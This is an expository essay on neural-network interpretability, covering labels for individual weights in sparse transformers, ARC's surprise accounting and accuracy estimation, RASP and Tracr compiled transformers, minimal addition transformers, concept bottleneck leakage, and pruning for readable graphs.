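Words have no counterpart to "largest number so far", and most names for the parts of a language model are labels. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested labels at the finest level of the graph, where each edge is one weight, by checking whether a single short description could cover all the text on which a given weight matters.

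The study took a random sample of the nonzero weights in the MLP layers of four small language models. The first was a sparse transformer trained on Python code, in which about 99% of the weights are zero. The second was a sparse transformer trained on simple stories, with about 98% zeros. The third, included for comparison, was a dense network with the same architecture and training data as the second. The fourth was Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

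For each sampled weight, they ran the model with the weight intact and again with it set to zero, and recorded how much the next-token probabilities changed at each position in the text. They collected the positions that accounted for the top 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side. A large language model then proposed up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false for a position, such as one that checks whether the token is *import* or *from*.

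To score a description f, they restored the weight only at the positions where f is true and measured how much of the damage this repaired. With CE for cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts the next token,

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_{\varnothing}-\mathrm{CE}_0}$$

where CE₀ belongs to the intact model, CE_∅ to the model with the weight at zero everywhere, and CE_f to the model with the weight restored where f is true. A recovery of 1 means that the weight is needed only where the description applies. Since a description that is true everywhere would also get a perfect recovery, they ran the opposite test too, restoring the weight only where f is false. They called the result the inverse, and it should be close to zero. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. To pass, a description needed a score of at least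 0.75 and had to apply to no more than half of the positions. A description that picks positions at random can expect a score of at most 0.5 under these rules.

The *import* or *from* description belongs to a weight in the Python model and has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. To catch descriptions that fit only the text they were derived from, the two researchers scored each weight's best description again on a fresh slice of text, and then on ten more. Their strictest criterion, which they called robust, required the average over those ten slices to pass the threshold reliably.

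| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract says that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights are interpretable, a range that matches none of these columns. Another version of the abstract, under the title *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the figures for one new slice. The absolute rates depend a good deal on the method. Replacing the language model that writes the descriptions changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models producing higher rates. Sparse models had higher rates than dense ones in every variant, so that comparison is more reliable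 than any single percentage.

The rates also depend on what the descriptions may refer to. One weight in the Python model helps prevent a closing quotation mark from appearing too early. When descriptions could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When they could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the best one scored 0.83. Some weights that failed the test may therefore have a simple role that these short functions could not express.

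A label on an edge mainly helps someone tracing the graph decide when to skip that edge. On a line of code without *import* or *from*, the weight in the example makes almost no difference. On a line that contains one of these words, the label doesn't describe what the weight contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their method finds when a weight matters, not what it computes. Coverage is also a problem. If 15% of edges had reliable labels, scattered at random, only about one path in 300 would have labels on three successive edges. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the robust test.

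Labelling whole neurons may not reduce the number of names needed, because a neuron's label can hide parts that a trace has to go through. One neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers, so "detects digits" is a fair label. But it has nine nonzero input weights, and their separate descriptions distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other things. A neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 86 input weights, the researchers described the 20 with the largest effects. Six of these raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs, three lower it on words like "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The neuron adds all of these effects into one number. The label "speech verb" describes when that number is high, but not how to calculate it.

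### Scoring an explanation by the length of a proof

The names so far leave gaps, and it is hard to judge by eye whether a gap matters. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others proposed a strict test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers and wrote several formal proofs, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy. A good explanation of the network should allow a short proof of a high minimum accuracy.

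ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which appeared alongside that paper, describes two extremes in proving how accurate a network is. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes very long and explains nothing. With four positions and 64 possible numbers at each, it would have to check 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. At the other extreme, proving that the network is right at least 0% of the time takes almost no work. The interesting proofs lie in between and use some knowledge of how the network works. If that knowledge justified checking the numbers three at a time, 64³ = 262,144 checks would be enough.

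In practice, the guaranteed accuracy fell as the proofs got shorter. According to ARC, this happens because a proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interact, even when the interaction is accidental and almost always harmless. Suppose one neuron detects curves in an image and passes the result to another. A proof about the second neuron has to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. A researcher would normally assume that no such neuron exists unless somebody finds one.

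ARC prefers what it calls a heuristic explanation, which relies on that kind of assumption, revised if someone points out further structure. The result is an estimate without a guarantee. For the transformer that Gross and colleagues studied, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums were.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate without a guarantee needs some other test of quality, since anyone can make up an explanation with enough adjustable parts to fit the facts. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence remains once we have the explanation:

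$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The surprise of the explanation counts the facts about the network that someone had to look up to write the explanation and that could have been different. A yes-or-no fact with even odds adds one bit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is for someone who knows those facts.

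ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without any explanation, each TRUE counts for one bit, like a coin flip that came up heads, so the total is 256 bits. Suppose we notice that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state. An OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, so each TRUE now counts for only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, and the total, including the bit of explanation, falls to about 107.25. Describing a pattern in the NOT gates takes another 15 bits and lowers the total only to 107.17. With 7 more bits, we can add that every AND in the top half of the circuit has an OR in the matching place in the bottom half. Together, these observations imply that the two halves always output opposite values. One of them must be TRUE, so the last gate always outputs TRUE, and the total is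 just the 23 bits of explanation.

The NOT-gate pattern was correct but explained almost nothing by itself. Names for a network's neurons may work the same way. Naming two-thirds of the neurons can give far less than two-thirds of a full explanation, because the last few names are needed to connect the others.

ARC considers its understanding of a network full when the total surprise, measured in bits, is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training put into selecting the network. Its clearest success is the trained network with two neurons and ten weights that picks the smaller of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs.

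After rescaling, the trained weights have the same signs as those of the hand-built version but not the same sizes. When x₀ is positive, the two neurons end up holding

$$A_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-\alpha x_0),\qquad B_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta x_0-x_1)$$

where α is at most 1 and β is at least 1. If both were exactly 1, A₂ would be the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀. Take α = 0.9 and β = 1.1 as an illustration, with the input (5, 4.8). Then A₂ is 0.3, although x₁ does not exceed x₀ at all, and B₂ is 0.7, although the real difference is 0.2. Read separately, both names are misleading. But if the logits weight the two neurons equally, what counts is B₂ − A₂ = 0.4, which is exactly twice the real difference. The errors cancel.

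To show that they cancel in the trained network too, ARC looked at the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. This difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. The network is right whenever the difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. ARC then added up the surprise:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
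- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four regions away from the line x₀ = x₁.
- 22 bits for the two regions that contain this line, where a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2¹¹ (11 bits for each region).

The total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this is plausibly what training had to put in, because a₀ and a₁ are unlikely to be nearly equal without it. The analysis also gives the error rate. In the last two regions, the network switches its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2¹¹, so the angle between that line and the correct one is about half that difference, in radians. The network is wrong in the thin wedge between the two lines, on both sides of the origin. Since all directions are equally likely for normally distributed inputs, the wrong share is 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or about 1 in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate.

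Checking regions one at a time works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows so quickly with network size. The next network that ARC analysed has four neurons, three inputs and 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC avoided checking every region by using approximate symmetries, which allow one check to replace several. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but the analysis was good enough to guide the design of an improved, hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time.

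### The challenge of the 432-weight network

ARC has not managed either kind of analysis for the 432-weight network. The five named neurons are not enough to derive its 95.3% accuracy, which also depends on the other eleven neurons and on the errors in the names. ARC has therefore issued an easier challenge that omits the bit count and requires only an accuracy estimate as efficient as sampling.

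Sampling means running the network on random sequences and counting the right answers. With 10,000 sequences, this takes about 26 million multiplications, and the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. A solution has to match that accuracy with the same amount of computation by reasoning from the weights. ARC suggests testing any proposed method on many copies of the network with random noise in their weights, so that a lucky guess about one network doesn't count.

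It is hard to define what counts as reasoning from the weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network with n true-or-false inputs whose average output appears to be 0 according to a rough analysis. Someone then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the kind of estimator ARC wants would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has used results from only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs and has not derived from the weights that the rest should be similar. If the output is always 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may change its estimate only when it is given that explanation.

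ARC conjectures that such methods can match sampling in general, if they have suitable information about the network's structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) illustrates how bold this conjecture is. If the conjecture holds, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play.

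No solution for the 432-weight network seems to have appeared so far, though some readers of ARC's post tried to find one in the comments. Martin Keane found that the network gets everything right if he sets all the inputs except the largest two to zero, so its mistakes must come from the interference of the other eight numbers. He also worked out which ReLUs are on at each step. This reduces the network to a linear calculation, but a different one for each of the 90 ways to place the two largest numbers in the ten positions. His analysis describes how the network separates the largest number from the second-largest, but it doesn't estimate the network's accuracy.

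ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights. The method passes a summary of the input distribution (averages, correlations and more complex statistics) through the layers, without running the network on any actual input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, it relies on the weights being random. Training can make very specific combinations of neurons important, and the summary omits most of them. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a public contest on similar problems, lists methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at ARC, says that the organisation does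 not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimate must use learned structure.

### Is an accuracy estimate a kind of understanding?

Most people would expect someone who understands a network to be able to say what it does with a particular input and why. A good estimate of the network's accuracy would not be enough. The work on random networks strengthens this objection, because ARC's method gives accurate estimates for networks with 1,024 hidden neurons without naming any of those neurons.

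ARC accepts most of this. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC writes that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and that human understanding is not its aim. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the probability of events too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

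Accuracy estimates are also useful to people who want readable graphs, because they can reveal when convincing names leave out most of what a network does. The five formulas for the 432-weight network read like the beginning of a complete account, and only trying to derive the 95.3% accuracy from them shows how much is missing. An "explanation" could pass this test by simply containing the right percentage, so ARC's conjecture requires one explanation to support good estimates for many related questions, chosen at random. A summary of a talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the conjecture could give interpretability a formal definition with a direct link to practical value.

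In one respect, tracing requires less of the names than estimating accuracy does, because a trace covers one input at a time. The names have to cover every node that affects the answer on that input, and their combined error has to be smaller than the gap between the two highest logits. A node can go unnamed if we can skip it. We mostly can't skip nodes in the 432-weight network, because almost every ablation Keane tried sharply reduced its accuracy. A person tracing this network has to carry the eleven unnamed neurons through all ten steps as bare numbers.

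## Networks whose quantities are named before the weights are set

Training left ARC's 432-weight network with eleven neurons that nobody can name. A person can avoid this problem by deciding what each node should hold and then choosing weights that make it hold that, so the names are right from the start. This requires knowing how to do the task, or at least which intermediate quantities it needs.

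### Logical formulas as networks

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts worked this way in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Their neurons either fire (1) or stay silent (0). A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier to reach its threshold and none of its inhibitory inputs did. McCulloch and Pitts showed how to build networks of these neurons from logical formulas.

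Three neurons, u, v and r, each with a threshold of 1, can compute whether exactly one of p and q is true, or in logical form, (p and not q) or (q and not p). Neuron u receives an excitatory input from p and an inhibitory one from q, so it holds the value of "p and not q". Neuron v has the same inputs with the roles swapped. Neuron r receives excitatory inputs from u and v. If p is 1 and q is 0, u fires, v does not, and r fires one step later. If p and q are both 1, each inhibits the neuron that the other excites, so u, v and r all stay silent.

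The graph has 5 nodes and 6 edges, and each node stands for part of the formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, u equals ReLU(p − q) and v equals ReLU(q − p). The two-neuron network that outputs the smaller of two numbers computes the same pair of differences in its second step.

### Programs that a transformer could run

Single true-or-false values are awkward for describing what a transformer does with a sequence. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss et al., 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose variables each hold one value for every position in the sequence. Its operations mirror those of a transformer. Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. The other two main operations, *select* and *aggregate*, together act as an attention head. *Select* compares positions and returns a table of which positions each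 one should read, and *aggregate* averages the values each position reads.

For example, suppose the three positions in a three-letter word hold the values 1, 2 and 3, and each position selects all earlier positions. The first position selects nothing and gets 0, the second gets 1, and the third gets 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

Reversing a string takes two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
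reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The length is not part of the input, so the program has to compute it too. One way is to put a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else, and have every position average these values over the whole string. The average is 1 divided by the length, and an elementwise operation inverts it. For the string "stop", the variables are:

| Node (one value per position) | s | t | o | p |
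|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 / length | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| length | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| opposite position | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| reversed string | p | o | t | s |

The position opposite 0 is 3, so at position 0 *flip* selects only the last letter, and the average of one letter is that letter. The graph needs only 6 nodes, including the letters, because each node is a whole row of values. The nodes would have the same names for a longer string.

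The *aggregate* operation computes an average, so it cannot count by itself. RASP also has *selector_width*, which returns the number of positions that each position selects. If every letter of "keep" selects the positions that hold the same letter, the widths are 1, 2, 2, 1, which is how often each letter occurs.

The named quantities depend on the algorithm a network implements, and several algorithms may perform the same task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used RASP to hard-code six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two count to look for duplicates. A person tracing one of the sorting networks would therefore see different quantities than in one of the counting networks.

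### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, so writing one variable doesn't change the others. A numerical variable gets one direction, and a variable with a fixed set of possible values gets one direction per value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest.

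If the reversing program handles strings of up to four letters from a 26-letter alphabet, it needs 65 channels, not counting any constants the compiler adds. The input letter and output letter take 26 channels each, the position, length and opposite position take four each, and 1/length takes one.

The *flip* step becomes an attention head. Its query reads the channels for the opposite position, its key reads the channels for the position, and its weights give a high score where the two match. Softmax always gives the other positions some attention, but the amount can be tiny. With a score of 10 for the match and 0 for the other three positions, 99.99% of the attention goes to the right letter. The head then copies that letter into the output channels. If a position selects nothing, its attention weights must still sum to 1, so Tracr directs the attention to a start marker in front of the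 string.

An MLP layer can compute the opposite position with neurons much like those of McCulloch and Pitts. One neuron adds the channels for "length 4" and "position 1" and subtracts 1. After the ReLU, its value is 1 only when both channels are 1, in which case it writes a 1 into the channel for "opposite position 2". Four possible lengths give ten valid pairs of length and position, so ten neurons cover every case.

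Unlike most trained networks, the compiled network has mostly zero weights and one meaning per channel. It has none of the superposition that training may produce, because compilation does not optimize for space. Compiled networks are therefore useful mainly as test cases for which researchers already know the right explanation. *TracrBench* (2024) describes an attempt to produce more of them by having language models write the RASP programs.

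RASP is only one possible source language. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) uses a language called PSL, whose programs consist of rules, each with a condition and an action. The condition corresponds to *select*, and executing the whole rule corresponds to *select* and *aggregate* together. PSL has no equivalent of RASP's elementwise operations, which correspond to MLP layers.

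### Training a network that converts to code

A compiler needs a finished program, but Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, let training find the program. They restricted the network so that whatever it learned could be written as a program. As in Tracr, every variable has its own channels. Training selects one variable for each attention head's queries, one for its keys and one for its values. It also selects a single matching key value for each possible query value, and the head reads from one position instead of blending several. The MLPs read so few variables that a table can list their output for every combination of inputs.

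Ordinary training has trouble with these all-or-nothing choices because it makes small changes to weights. Friedman and colleagues trained probabilities over the choices, sampled from them during training, and kept the most likely ones at the end. A script then prints the network as Python code that computes the same outputs.

Programs trained with the method learned to reverse, sort and count short sequences and to check whether brackets match. Accuracy was above 98% on six of these seven tasks and about 76% on the seventh, which is to list the symbols in order of frequency. Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on real text, for tasks such as finding the names of people and places.

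Friedman and colleagues note that people can inspect these programs with a debugger, but found the programs complicated and sometimes unintuitive. The largest networks for the short tasks had three layers with eight heads each, so a reader has 24 attention steps to follow. A person could sort a list of distinct numbers in RASP with two uses of *select*, one to count how many numbers are smaller than each number and one to move each number to that position. For many tasks where training fell short, Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect program by hand in the form the network was allowed to use, so the training method had missed a solution that was available to it. This problem got worse with longer inputs.

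The restrictions also fix the form of the variables but not their meaning. Training determines what value 5 of a particular head's output stands for, and someone still has to work that out from the code. So a Transformer Program is easier to trace than an ordinary network, but its variables are not named in advance as a compiled network's are.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) lists several follow-ups, including *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) and a tool that translates the programs into logical formulas for Z3, an automatic solver. A solver can check a property for every input of a given length, which no test set can do. Huang and colleagues drop the restrictions and try to recover RASP programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way.

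### The smallest transformer that can add

AdderBoard is a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos started it in 2026. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random additions right. It must use attention and produce the answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs it may not contain any logic specific to addition. Papailiopoulos ranks trained weights separately from weights set by hand, and the second ranking shows how small people have made networks with planned quantities.

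The contest grew out of an experiment with two AI coding agents, in which Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex trained one with 1,644. In March 2026, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reported a trained network with 57 parameters, then the smallest known. The hand-coded record was 10 parameters in the spring, and in October *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a design with 5. An AI agent produced this design in eight minutes from the rules alone, and it passed all 10,010 test additions.

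A hand-coded competition entry with 36 counted parameters is a good example of planned quantities. Its designer, who competes as alexlitz, explains it in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The network converts the digits into one running total, then writes the total out from the left, subtracting each digit as it goes, without ever handling a carry explicitly.

The first quantity is the digit, which occupies one channel. The second is its place value (1, 10, 100 and so on). An attention head computes this with ALiBi, a standard technique that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. With a slope of ln 10, each step back divides the attention weight by ten. The head attends only to the start marker, the plus sign and the equals sign, so its output shrinks tenfold with every digit after a marker and jumps back up at the next marker. After the equals sign, the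 place values are negative. The head uses a variant of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator. Because all its scores are near −30, the denominator stays almost exactly 1, and dividing by it barely changes the powers of ten.

An MLP layer with gated ReLUs, which can multiply two values, computes the third quantity, digit times place value. In the second layer, one head averages these products over all the tokens so far. The calculation requires their sum, but attention only gives averages, the same limitation that prevents *aggregate* from counting. Another head therefore computes 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of tokens so far, and the network multiplies each candidate answer by that value instead of scaling the average up to a sum.

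The final quantities are ten scores, one for each candidate digit d. Each is minus the distance between the remaining total and d + 0.5 times the current place value. Scaled down to two-digit numbers, 47 + 38 works like this:

| Digit to write | Remaining total | Place value | Total ÷ place value | Closest d + 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 85 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| second | 85 | 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
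| third | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 and 5.5 | 5 |

Adding 0.5 makes the closest candidate the right one whenever a nonzero amount is left for later digits. At the last digit nothing is left, so 4 and 5 tie, and the design has to round up. In the first row, the network has read seven tokens including the start marker, so it holds 85/8 = 10.625. It compares this with 50/8 = 6.25 for the digit 0 and 150/8 = 18.75 for the digit 1, and picks 0. With 10-digit numbers, the total has up to 11 digits, more than 32-bit numbers can hold accurately, so the network uses 64-bit numbers.

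### Few parameters, many steps

The figure of 36 depends heavily on what counts as a parameter. The code for alexlitz's network, *TinyAdder*, counts a value copied to several places once and a weight that passes a number on unchanged as zero. The ordinary weight tables contain 95 nonzero entries. alexlitz also has a 9-parameter version that he describes as pushing the rules. AdderBoard counts shared weights once and leaves out fixed position codes, while the rules of a similar contest, given in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, include frozen parameters as well as trained ones. In a later session, Ganesan's agents got the count down to one parameter by moving four of the five weights into the program as constants, which didn't change the calculation.

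The size of the graph is a separate count. A full addition in the 36-parameter network involves 33 positions, from the start marker to the second-to-last digit of the answer. If we give every position a node for its digit, place value and product, and add nodes for the average, scaling factor and candidate scores at the 11 positions where the network writes a digit, the graph has 231 nodes. The 11 averages alone have 308 edges leading into them. The graph is still fairly easy to follow, because every node has one of only six names.

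The quantities in a trained adder are not named in advance. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains an earlier network of Zarechnev's, in which training placed the ten digits along an arc of a circle. Attention averages the points for the two digits being added, the height of the average point indicates their sum, and two hidden neurons detect whether that sum is at least 10. To get from 67 parameters to 57, Zarechnev used one table of ten weights to form the values that attention reads, carry the hidden neurons' output back to the residual stream, and help compute the logits. A forward pass still multiplies by the table in all three places, so sharing the weights removed no edges from the computational graph, but it made the weights harder to name because each now has three roles. Zarechnev also reports that the smaller network handles carries in a qualitatively different way, so the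 explanation of the earlier network no longer fits.

Zarechnev put the number of parameters in a learned network at 1.43 times that in a hand-coded one, but he was comparing his network with hand-coded ones of about 40 parameters. Compared with Ganesan's 5 parameters, the factor is more than 11, although the comparison is rough because the parameters were counted differently. Part of the gap comes from designs that training could hardly find. alexlitz doubts that a transformer could learn his design, because it has very large logits and needs 64-bit numbers. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimates that a recurrent network would need fewer than ten parameters, with one neuron for the current digit and one for the carry. Much of the difficulty is therefore in getting a transformer to imitate a loop.

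Writing weights by hand is slow, which kept this approach to small exercises, but AI coding tools have begun to change that. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Weight-Space Micromachines*, had Claude Code write small modules directly as weights and attach them to existing language models. A calculator module raised accuracy on multiplying 4- and 5-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Nine modules together raised the score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 41% to 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. A module leaves the model's output unchanged until it switches on. People can read and test what each module computes, but the language model that uses the result is no easier to trace than before.

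### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Nobody can write down an algorithm for recognising a bird in a photograph, but people can list quantities that ought to help, such as wing colour and beak shape. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2020, build such a list into the middle of a network. The first part computes one node for each concept from the image, and the second part sees only these nodes and predicts the species. Training needs images in which people have labelled the concepts as well as the species. When the two parts train together, the quantity to minimise is

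$$\text{error on the answer} + \lambda \times \text{total error on the concepts}$$

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If a user sees that the model has got a concept wrong, they can correct the node and rerun the second part. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, still lists concept bottlenecks among the architectures that are interpretable by construction.

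Unlike the nodes of a compiled program, these nodes can carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. A concept node usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the second part of the network can use its exact value. If two species both have red wings and no other concept distinguishes them, the first part could still output 0.90 for one and 0.99 for the other. A person reading the node would correctly take both values to mean "red wings", while the second part could separate the species with a cut-off at 0.95.

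Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their network used two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, to tell odd digits from even ones in images that contained neither. Both concepts are false for every such image, so they should not help. The network still did clearly better than chance because the exact values of the two nodes varied with the shape of the digit. Leakage also undermines corrections by users. Someone who changes the value for red wings from 0.90 to 1 because the wings really are red would switch the predicted species.

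The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. This makes each value match its name, much as the discrete variables of a Transformer Program do, but accuracy falls if the list of concepts is incomplete. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) kept the rounding and made up for the lost accuracy with a model that predicts concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the earlier ones, and has a separate side channel for whatever the list leaves out. The unnamed information has its own nodes, so a reader can see how much the answer depends on them. Almudévar and colleagues (2025) added a penalty during training for any information in a node beyond the concept it stands for.

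These remedies apply to the nodes in the middle. The part of the network that computes "red wings" from the pixels is usually an ordinary dense network, so someone tracing the graph from the input has to work through all of it before reaching the first named node.

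## Removing connections so that the graph can be read

The image-processing part of a concept bottleneck model is hard to trace because each neuron there usually has an edge from every value in the previous layer. Setting a weight to exactly zero removes its edge for every input.

A neuron with 784 nonzero weights adds up 784 products, and few such sums have a short description. A sum is much more likely to have one if only four weights are nonzero and the values they multiply already have names. We can also remove a neuron from the graph if all its outgoing weights are zero. If all its incoming weights are zero, the neuron has the same value on every input, so we can replace it with a bias.

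Activation sparsity saves less work than weight sparsity does. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the layer has 1,000 edges instead of a million. If all the weights are nonzero but only ten neurons are active on a given input, only ten values feed into the next layer. But a person working by hand would still have to compute all 1,000 sums, each of 1,000 products, to find out which ten neurons are active.

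### Early pruning for legibility

Researchers were already removing parts of networks to make them easier to understand in the 1980s. In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, compared the inside of a network to "a big pile of goo" and proposed trimming it down to the neurons that matter. They defined the relevance of neuron i as the amount by which the error E rises when the neuron is removed. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for each neuron, so they estimated it instead. They imagined multiplying each neuron's value by a coefficient α, which is normally 1, and calculated how quickly the error changes as α starts to fall:

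$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i} \approx -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

One of their examples shows why they did not just remove the smallest weights. In a network with four inputs, the first alone determined the right answer. The second and third were correlated with the answer (0.6 and 0.2) but added nothing to the first. After training, the average weights from the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, reflecting the correlations. The estimated relevances were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, which were correctly high only for the first input.

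In another example, a network had to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones using seven features, such as whether the train had a long car or white wheels. Two features are enough, but only two of the 21 possible pairs work. Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly trained the network and removed the least relevant input until two were left. They ended up with one of the two working pairs in all 100 runs, whereas removing inputs at random would succeed 9.5% of the time.

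They were also willing to give up some accuracy for a simpler network. They trained a network with two hidden neurons to answer "yes" if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. One neuron learned the rule (A and B both on) and had a relevance of 1.49. The other learned the exception (all inputs off) and had a relevance of 0.17. Removing the second neuron leaves a network that can be described as "A and B" and is right in 15 of the 16 possible cases.

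Masumi Ishikawa's method, structural learning with forgetting, removes connections during training. He proposed it in 1989 and set it out in a journal article in 1996. As Ishikawa explains in *A Sparse Modeling Approach to Clarifying the Mechanism of Information Compression*, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\text{squared error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

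The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever the weight's size. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. The remaining weights end up too small, which makes the network less accurate, so a second stage of training applies the penalty only to weights below a threshold. Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994) used the method in *Discovery of Rules and Generalization by Structural Learning of Neural Networks* to find logical rules that separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

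Ishikawa later applied it to a network that compresses 21 measurements of fetal heart rate and contractions into five numbers and then reconstructs them. The resulting network was sparse enough that a person could follow individual paths from input to output. One of the five middle neurons carried a single measurement, and the network reproduced 99.8% of that measurement's variance. The other four carried groups of two, two, three and eight measurements, and the network reproduced only 69% of their variance. The drawing of the network leaves out weights of 0.1 or less.

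### Fewer weights or a clearer picture

A 2020 experiment tested whether removing weights makes a network's graph readable, using a network that classified handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, two layers of 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, with 26,432 weights between them. It classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. The experimenters removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their values before training, and trained the network again. With only 539 weights left, about 2% of the original, the network still classified 90.5% of the images correctly.

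They then drew the pruned network as a graph in which single operations, such as one multiplication, have their own nodes. It had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges. Most of these come from the 539 weights, since each weight adds a multiplication node with one edge in and one edge out. Parts of the graph were possible to follow, but it was too tangled to give much insight.

In a second attempt, the experimenters left the first layer dense. Each neuron in that layer has one weight for each of the image's 784 pixels, so they drew its weights as a picture, with green for positive and red for negative. The neuron's sum is high when the digit's strokes cover green areas and avoid red ones. Because they no longer pruned the first layer, they could prune the other two much harder than before and still get 93.5% accuracy. The graph for each output now fitted in one diagram, although the network kept about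 95% of its original weights, nearly fifty times as many as the first version had.

The number of nonzero weights is therefore a poor measure of how readable a graph is. A person can take in 784 weights at a glance if they form a picture, but not if they are a list of edges. But nobody can calculate the neuron's value by looking at the picture, so a person tracing this graph has to get the first layer's values from a computer and can do only the later steps by hand. Those later steps were easy to follow, but it was harder than in the first version to tell from some of the pictures what their neurons detected.

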